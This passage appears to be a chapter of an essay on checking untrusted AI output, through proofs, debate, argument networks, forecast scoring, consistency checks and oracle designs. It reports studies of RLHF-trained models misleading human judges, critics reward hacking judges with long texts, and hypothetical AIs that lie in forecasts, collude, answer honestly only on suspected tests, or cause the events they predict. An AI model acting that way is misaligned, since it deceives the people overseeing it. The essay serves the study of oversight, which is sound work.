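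One remedy is to require an input that makes the program fail, as in Leike's example, and have a computer test it before a person sees the report. Bun's developers do something similar with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. By July they had run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, about 100 billion times. When an input causes a failure, Claude writes a pull request that reproduces and fixes it, and people review the result. This had led to around 15 pull requests, a manageable number to read. The method works well for crashes, but much less well for complaints like "this design will be hard to maintain", which no input can demonstrate.

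### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can show that a program meets a formal specification for every input, including those nobody would think of testing. The methods are close to those of proof assistants like Lean. For a program that sorts a list, the specification must require the output to be in increasing order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would meet the specification. A proof that the program meets both conditions rules out every wrong answer, but it doesn't establish how long the program takes or whether it also copies the list somewhere else.

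In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models could write a program and a proof for a given formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a lot since, so current ones would probably do better.

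Failures here waste time and computing but do little harm, because the proof checker rejects them. However, these models started from existing specifications, which someone has to write.

Understanding a specification can be a big job. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the verification of a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls everything else on a computer. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, the proof about 200,000 lines, and the most abstract specification about 4,900. An AI could now do much of the work on the proof, and nobody would have to read the proof. But people would still have to read and understand the specification, which is more than half as long as the program itself.

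Specifying ordinary software can take at least as much work as writing it. A full specification of Bun would have to cover the JavaScript language, several network protocols, and a long list of quirks that users rely on. Someone who asks for an app may not know what they want until they have tried a first version. With so much work involved, the asker would be tempted to have the AI write the specification too.

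Proving only some of a program's properties can still be quite useful. People might prove that a parser never reads outside its own memory, even if nobody has specified every detail of what it should accept. The short specifications that matter most for safety are often of this kind, because they define what a program must never do.

### Asking for a program instead of an answer

This is also relevant to requests that aren't about software. Barstad proposed that people who want answers from an untrusted AI should ask it for a program that produces them. He wanted these programs to be specialised (built for one narrow kind of task), transparent (as easy to understand as possible) and verifiable.

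He used chess to explain the idea. People ask the AI for a program that finds good moves in any position, rather than for a good move in one position and the reasons for it. They can read how the program searches and test it against other chess programs that have more computing power. If it keeps winning, it is a strong chess program, whatever the goals of the AI that wrote it.

Asking for a program has several advantages over asking for moves. The AI has to write the program before it knows which positions people care about, so it can't as easily tailor a bad answer to an important question. A program for a narrow task is also easier to read and to prove things about than a general system. And people can reuse the program. If a careful review takes 500 hours and the program then answers a million questions, that is less than two seconds of review per answer.

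Barstad would also look at how general the program is. A calculator should add every pair of numbers in the same way, so special circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious. He suggested using other programs to look for ways to make a program simpler and more general, which would tend to remove unjustified special cases. Some special cases are justified. For example, a calendar program has to treat 1900 differently from 2000 because only 2000 was a leap year. Reviewers can recognise this because they know the calendar, but they may not be able to tell a real exception from an invented one in a program that predicts how a new material behaves.

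His other main test is to ask for several programs that do the same job by different methods, preferably from different AI systems, and treat any disagreement as suspicious. Suppose three programs each answer 1% of questions wrongly. All three will be wrong together once in a million questions if their mistakes are independent, but once in a hundred if they share the same weakness.

Independence is hard to get even among people. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder, and several students got them wrong. AI systems trained on much the same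 text probably share more weaknesses than those students did, and if they are unaligned they might also choose to agree, as Christiano's genies might.

The main objection, which Barstad raises himself, is that a program could pass every check and still contain unwanted behaviour that shows up only in conditions nobody tried. That behaviour need not come from any single line that a reviewer could point to. Many useful programs also have to work outside the range of conditions in which they were tested. For example, people can check a program's predictions against the results of past experiments, but they want it to predict the results of experiments that no one has done yet.

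Barstad answers that people can make such behaviour harder to hide. They could have the AI write only an outline and let simpler programs, which they have already checked, fill in the parts. They could also test the finished program on data the AI never had. He doesn't claim that these measures would guarantee anything, and he leaves open how unlikely they could make hidden behaviour. This caution seems right because the measures reduce the number of places people need to check, but work best for programs like the chess player, where people can already test most of what they care about.

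### Checking a model that no one can read

Barstad wanted people to be able to read his programs, but many of the most useful programs today are neural networks, which learn from examples and contain billions of numbers instead of readable steps. Reviewers can't look through a network for special cases, though they can still measure how often it is right.

A hospital can measure how often a model misreads scans by trying it on 1,000 scans with known answers. This gives the error rate to within about three percentage points, however complicated the model is. It is harder to know whether the model is as good as it should be. Suppose it is wrong 12% of the time. The scans may be hard to read, or the AI that supplied the model may have withheld one that is wrong only 4% of the time. "No model of this type does much better" is an absence claim, and the obvious way to check it is to train a model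 from scratch, which takes far more data than the test.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether an untrusted prover could reduce the resources this check needs. The prover supplies a model and supporting evidence, and the verifier compares these with a small random sample of its own. The verifier should accept the model if it is close to the best of its type and reject it otherwise, even when the prover cheats.

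They proved that checking a model this way can take much less data than learning one. For one simple type of model, which divides a line into intervals and gives each a label, the data needed for learning grows with the number of intervals, while the data needed for checking grows roughly with its square root. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 10,000 intervals would take about 10,000 examples to learn but only about 100 to check. For another type, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for the right answer to each, while the verifier needs only random examples, which are usually much easier to get. But they also found a type for which checking takes almost as much data as learning.

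These are theorems about fairly simple mathematical models, and nobody has such a protocol for the large networks in current use. They also guarantee only average performance over the examples the verifier draws, so a model that is right on 99.9% of scans can pass even if the remaining 0.1% all come from patients with the same rare tumour. If the hospital later buys a different scanner, the guarantee no longer applies, because the new images come from a different source than those used in the check.

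## An expert question the asker cannot look up

People can test a program on many inputs, but often they want the answer to a single question. Suppose someone asks an AI which of two compounds a chemical reaction will mainly produce. The question has a definite answer, which a trained chemist could work out. A person without that training has only the AI's answer and explanation to judge by, and a deceptive AI could write a convincing explanation for the wrong compound.

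### Judges who know less than the AI

To find out how often people fall for such answers, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. They create this gap by hiding from the judge a text that the AI can read, recruiting judges from outside the field, setting a short time limit, or having a weaker AI do the judging. They use the true answer only for scoring.

Many of these studies use QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about texts of several thousand words. Readers with unlimited time determined the right answer to each question, and researchers pair it with the wrong answer that seemed most tempting. A judge who hasn't seen the text is in a similar position to a layperson with a question about chemistry.

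*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a hopeful early result. People who answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. But this doesn't show that they could tell when the assistant was wrong. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the assistant gets 70% right. If the person answers the ones they know and copies the assistant on the rest, they get 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 76% right without evaluating any of the assistant's arguments.

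*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data from that experiment and found signs of this strategy. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly, though they may also have talked longer about harder questions. The strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

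In a new study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was usually right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no difference overall, although it helped on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people checked the model's long answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, so a web search is not a dependable check on an AI that has already given its opinion.

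### Training on approval

Training chat models on human approval can make wrong answers harder to catch, because it also rewards the wrong answers that people approve of.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. They trained one small language model on reading questions and another on programming problems, each with a reward that imitated human approval. For reading, the reward came from a separate model that had learned to predict people's judgements. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

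After training, people approved of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong programs they accepted also rose, from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong reading answers, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward based on judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

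The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

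Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests the approval-based reward caused the problem. The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

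The exact figures apply to hurried checking, since evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and the average passage would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The models were also small and are now old. But a developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three had improved.

### How a debate works

An AI that answers alone has nobody to point out its mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and others suggested a remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which two equally capable AIs argue in front of a judge:

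1. People ask a question, and the AIs defend different answers.
2. The AIs take turns to argue for their own answer and attack the other one.
3. The judge, who may know much less than either AI, picks a winner.
4. In training, the winner gains what the loser loses.

The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If so, an AI's best way to win is to tell the truth, even if truth is not one of its goals.

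*AI safety via debate* gives the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to check only three numbers, so the rules make Alice split her total between two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until the range is small enough for the judge to check.

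| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 + 11 | 15 + 10 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 + 5 | 6 + 4 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 2 |
| 88–100 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 98–100 | 1 | the judge checks | |

Alice's two parts must add up to her total, so she has to put the extra prime in one of them, and Bob picks that one each time. The judge ends up looking at 98, 99 and 100. Two of them are even and the other is divisible by 3, so Alice loses. If she had said 25, she could have given the true count every time, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. With a limit of a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

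Irving and others proved that if both debaters play perfectly and the debate has a polynomial number of steps, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the same large class of problems that interactive proofs cover. For example, a judge may have no way to work out whether White can force a win from some position in Go with a limited number of turns. But if one debater says yes and the other says no, they can play the game out. The judge only has to confirm that the moves are legal and see who won, and with perfect play the debater who was right always wins.

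Perfect play may take an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore designs debates that the honest side can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with far more. A debate can also be very long, which could take too much of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to look at only a tiny part of the transcript. The number of places the judge must check grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number.

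None of this protects against a judge who gets the last step wrong. If the judge thinks 99 is prime, Alice wins. Zhang and colleagues point out that in formal analyses of debate, an efficient algorithm does the verifying and needs only a few human judgements. In practice, a person may do all the verifying and do some of it badly. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

### Debates about hidden stories

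The first clear success came from debates between people. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story, but the debaters could show them short quotations that the software had confirmed, up to about 1.8% of the story per round.

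After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who continues twice and then assigns a 90% probability to the right answer scores about −0.25, or about −3.4 if that probability is only 10%. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they believed and stopping once they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

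For comparison, other judges took part in what researchers call consultancy, questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, while the honest debater had missed something useful in 46% of the mistakes in debates. Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilful speakers should make debates more reliable and consultancies less so. But when GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, they found no difference between debates and consultancies.

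In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction about skill. They made language models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to pick the most convincing. Human judges were 88% accurate when such models debated, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Language model judges were 76%, 54% and 48% accurate in the same three conditions. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. For questions about hidden stories, then, the truth did have an advantage in debate.

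But these judges had confirmed quotations, which few people with expert questions have. Neither side can dispute a confirmed quotation, so it works a little like a certificate. Part of the benefit may have come from the debaters finding the right passages, rather than from the judge becoming better at weighing arguments. No passage settles the chemistry question, and the judge may not understand the evidence even when both debaters present it fairly.

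### Debates with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers chose at random which answer the adviser had to defend. This comparison is generous to debate, because an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is worse than no adviser for anyone who tends to believe what the adviser says.

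The advantage over a judge working alone was much less clear. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the 2024 study found weak or no effects when the judge could see all the information, and examines when debate does help in such cases. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees and why, so neither has to defend an answer it doesn't believe. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a computer can check the answers to both afterwards.

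The critic helped in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It had no measurable effect in the other two. Only the successful pairings had both a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and a judge that tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat the link between these traits and the critic's success as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairings. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

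On code and puzzles, a critic can give the judge something to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. Scientific claims are harder to check this way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In total, 507 people took part in five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

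Debate helped these judges correct false beliefs, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But guessing would give 50%, and 57.6% is far below the 88% that judges reached on hidden stories. The debates were short, with three speeches of at most 100 words from each side, and longer ones might have done better.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those in which judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

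Language models were less consistent judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. People who plan to save time by having a weaker AI judge the debates would therefore need to test that AI on the type of question it will judge.

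### Tricks and long speeches

A debater can also try to win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue over who committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, one side repeated an early impression, slipped in logical fallacies, used professional-sounding jargon, or spoke at greater length. The debaters weren't allowed to invent facts. In a sample of 369 judges, these rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

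The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and the study couldn't establish an effect for any single trick. Liu and colleagues also kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. More importantly, when they added a trick to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never got to point out the fallacy, which is the protection a debate is supposed to provide. The study shows that judges respond to unanswered tricks, but it didn't test how much a good answer would help.

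Training gives the debaters time to discover tricks by themselves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF is training on an AI's approval instead of a person's.) At first the judge saw only the solutions. Its approval rose during training, but accuracy eventually fell, a more severe form of what happened with human approval. The researchers then added a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution.

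With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and no longer fell as training continued. Rewarding the model for the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy from falling matters more than the two extra points, because on questions without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

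This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's speeches. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. A critic that wins nearly every time is easy to notice, but it would be much harder to notice one that used a subtler trick on a few important questions if nobody knew the right answers.

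### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could count each half and see which count was wrong. In a harder debate, he might know that Alice's argument contains a flaw but be unable to say where it is. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and others, 2025) illustrates this problem with a debate about whether a number is prime. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, which neither debater can do. Bob knows Alice is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its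 factors. But the rules make him pick one range to dispute, and he has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the right one. Alice will almost certainly win, and she doesn't need to know which claim is false either.

In this example the judge could run the quick test too. For a thousand-step argument about biology or economics, there may be no such test. Letting Bob win by saying "there is a flaw somewhere" wouldn't help, because he could say that about a true argument as well.

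The proposed solution changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice can object that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate then continues on the disputed claim. In the example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. He then expects one of them to be false, as he has said all along. To show that his estimates are badly wrong, Alice would have to know which range contains the factor, and she is no better at finding it than he is.

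This creates a problem for honest arguments. Suppose Alice is right, and her argument is a chain of 1,000 true steps that all have to hold. Bob could again give each step a probability of 99.9%. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, and Alice can hardly dispute any single estimate because each is so nearly right. The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, and that Alice can find them. An argument is stable if its conclusion hardly changes when the estimates change slightly, for instance because several separate lines of evidence support the conclusion.

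Many scientific conclusions rest on several lines of evidence, but most long mathematical proofs and many engineering calculations don't. Nobody knows how many of the questions people would want to ask a superhuman AI have stable arguments. The result also covers what good debaters can do, but doesn't show that training will produce them. Elasky and colleagues point out that the case for debate as a safety method also relies on assumptions about whether training converges and how widely the AIs explore strategies.

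### Barstad's argument networks

Barstad proposed a related method that doesn't need a live debate. An AI breaks its argument into a network of small pieces, each either an assumption or a single step of reasoning. Reviewers judge the pieces separately, preferably without knowing what the whole network argues for. People would take too long to review a large network, so software would predict how they would judge most of the pieces. A set of rules then scores the network based on these predictions and on features such as the number of assumptions.

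People can test rules for scoring arguments by asking AIs for the highest-scoring arguments they can build for and against a claim. If both score high, the rules can't be relied on to identify the truth. Suppose the rules accept any list of whole numbers that multiply to 97 as an argument that 97 isn't prime. An AI can offer 1 × 97, and it can also give a good argument that 97 is prime. People can tell from the contradiction that the rule is bad, even if they don't know whether 97 is prime. This makes the test attractive for questions whose answers nobody knows.

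Wentworth objected that rules can be free of contradictions and still favour falsehoods. He saw nothing in the proposal that would reveal when reviewers lack the expertise to judge the pieces, or don't realise that they lack it. For much of the twentieth century, for example, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, although bacteria cause a large share of them. Reviewers with that training would probably have made the same mistake consistently, accepting arguments for stress and rejecting arguments for bacteria.

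Barstad agreed that consistency isn't enough. He replied that people could also require the rules to be short and general, to work without information about an argument's subject, and to give correct results on everything people can test. He thought it would be hard to design such rules to fail only on a few chosen questions. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that an AI might try to build its own falsehoods into the rules. It's a weaker answer to the problem of mistakes the reviewers already share, because rules that simply trust the reviewers will reproduce those mistakes without any special design. Barstad intended the method for future superhuman systems and reported no experiments with it.

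### From known answers to unknown ones

Experiments with known answers are good for showing that a method fails. If short debates leave people only a little better than chance on obscure science, nobody should rely on short debates for science that no human understands. Successes are harder to generalize to such questions. Any judge in the hidden-story studies could have become an expert by reading the story for an hour, but a judge facing a question beyond every living scientist has nothing to read. Researchers can at least measure how accuracy changes as the gap between judge and AI grows. Elasky and colleagues describe one such study, by Engels and others, which compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap, but in all four games oversight succeeded less often as the stronger system's lead grew.

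How useful a judge's accuracy is also depends on the AI. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. Someone who believes everything accepts all 50 wrong answers. A judge who is right 88% of the time, on good and bad answers alike, accepts only 6 of them but also rejects 114 of the 950 right ones. Believing everything may be the better policy if the AI makes honest mistakes on unimportant questions. If it lies about what matters most, catching those lies may be worth rejecting 114 good answers, but the judge could accept more than 6 wrong answers if the AI can predict which lies the judge will miss.

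As with the audited oracle, an AI may argue honestly only on questions it thinks are tests. Researchers could make the tests harder to spot by mixing real questions with ones whose answers experts have found but not yet published. However, the AI might still recognise questions that no expert can answer.

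## A forecast

People can check a forecast only once the outcome is known, but checking it then takes no expertise. If an AI gives a 70% chance that a river will flood by June, anyone can find out in July whether it flooded, and the AI can't argue with the result. By then, though, it is too late for a town to use the forecast to prepare.

### Scoring a forecaster

Waiting also settles less than it seems to. A dry spring doesn't show that the 70% was wrong, because an honest forecaster who says 70% expects no flood three times in ten. People therefore score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score:

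(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the river floods and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to score (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21 by reporting 70%, compared with 0.30 by reporting 100% and 0.25 by reporting 50%. Any answer other than 70% has a worse expected score. But the argument works only for forecasters who care only about their score and can't influence the event.

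An AI with other aims can lie occasionally without much effect on its average score. Suppose one has averaged 0.15 over many questions. It thinks a bank has a 60% chance of collapsing, but says 5% because a collapse would suit it. When the bank collapses, the AI scores about 0.90 instead of 0.16, which worsens its average over 1,000 questions by less than 0.001. People may not recognise the lie, since events honestly given a 5% chance still happen about one time in twenty.

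The AI can also tell from the date in a question how long it will be before anyone scores the answer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of a system built by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. In five minutes, the system estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A good record on questions about next month's news is some evidence of the system's skill, but nobody can score this answer for years.

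Companies can shorten the wait by giving an AI only old data and asking about events that have happened since. With data up to 2016, they could test ten-year forecasts in an afternoon. The test fails if the AI has already learned what happened, for instance in training, because it could then fake an excellent record.

People can score a conditional forecast, such as what a new policy would do to the crime rate, only if they adopt the policy. An AI trying to stop a policy can falsely predict disaster, and if people believe it and drop the policy, they won't find out that the forecast was false. Even honest systems may find conditional questions harder. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

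### How good AI forecasters are

AI has almost caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

Its spring tournament compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was

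100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25 in 2026, according to Metaculus, compared with about −20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals had given a 60% chance to what happened, these scores would mean the bots gave it about 59% in 2026 and 49% in 2025. The 2026 gap is too small to show which team was better, but nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

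Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, warns that recent tournament results are more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head contests. But the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

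These results measure forecasting skill on questions that people can soon score. Greater skill makes an honest AI more useful, but it also helps a dishonest one judge which false forecasts people will believe.

### A test that needs no waiting

People can catch some bad forecasts immediately by asking related questions. Suppose an AI gives event A a 60% chance and gives "not A" a 50% chance. If it stands by these numbers, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if A doesn't. Someone sells it both:

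| | A happens | A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of both tickets | −$1.10 | −$1.10 |
| Ticket on A pays | $1.00 | $0 |
| Ticket on "not A" pays | $0 | $1.00 |
| AI's result | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The AI loses ten cents whatever happens. If its two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the other person could buy both tickets from it instead. If its forecasts obey all the rules of probability, no one can set up a sure loss of this kind.

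In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such rules to test AI systems whose answers people can't judge directly. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one. Fluri and colleagues found GPT-4 very inconsistent. It sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, although a record can only stand or improve.

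Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. Yet doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. When the researchers searched for bad cases rather than picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many failures. So even a system far beyond human ability can make mistakes that a beginner can recognise, and random checks may miss most of them.

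*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit that someone betting against it could guarantee. The paper tested ten consistency rules and counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least about as large as it would be for the 60% and 50% forecasts above. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite when the questions came from forecasting sites, and 52% when they came from news articles.

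More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. It reached 0.92 for the rule that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and part of the correlation may exist because stronger models do better at both. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which people can run before the answers are known.

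Recent models still fail some of these tests. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked whether seven models' probabilities for an event were consistent with their probabilities for it in different cases. For instance, the chance of a flood should equal the average of its chances in a wet and a dry spring, weighted by how likely each spring is. Two frontier models came within about two percentage points on average, while others stayed inconsistent when the questions were reworded.

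### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass these checks and still be useless. One who answers 50% to every question, for example, never gives contradictory probabilities for an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they used, but not reliably more accurate.

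Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did better by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This improved the Brier score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 from 0.152 to 0.138 and cut its inconsistencies by 82–90%. When they instead used a language model without this training, the forecasts became perfectly consistent, but their Brier score got 4% worse.

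Those forecasters were trying to be right, but a deceptive AI can make its answers consistent by deriving them all from the same false story. Imagine an AI that thinks a dam has a 30% chance of failing within ten years but wants people to leave it unrepaired. It says 2%, then gives a 98% chance that the dam survives and a 1% chance that it fails within five years. No set of bets at these odds guarantees a profit, because all three answers would be right if the dam were sounder.

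Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect lies, on the assumption that consistency is easier when telling the truth. That is plausible for a liar who improvises each answer, but a capable AI could work out every answer from the same altered picture of the world, with little more effort than answering truthfully would take.

Consistency checks are more useful when combined with waiting. If the false story about the dam implies that less water will seep through it next month, people can measure the seepage and compare. The AI then needs a story that differs from the truth only in ways nobody will observe soon. Such a story is easier to construct about a sudden collapse than about a gradual process like silt building up behind the dam.

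### Forecasts that change events

The forecast discussed so far doesn't affect what it predicts, but published forecasts often do. Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise. A prediction that prices will fall comes true in the same way, because people sell. The oracle's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it predicted the market or moved it.

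Rewarding accuracy can then make an oracle dangerous even if it has no other aim. Suppose it must publish the chance of a bank run and is choosing between two forecasts. If it says 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it says 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, which makes the chance 99%. Its expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second, so the oracle does better by causing the run, which also improves its track record.

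Warnings have the opposite problem. People who ask about a coming flood hope to prevent the damage, and if they succeed, the forecast will be wrong. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to keep quiet about dangers that people could prevent, or to describe them so that nobody acts.

### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs to deal with this. The first, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

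1. People ask a question that events will settle by a fixed date, such as how many cases of cholera a city will have in the next six months.
2. The oracle gives its answer to a computer, which keeps it sealed.
3. A random device, which the oracle can't predict or influence, decides whether to hide the answer. It might do so once in 100 questions.
4. If the answer is hidden, people wait until the date without reading it. An automatic system then compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
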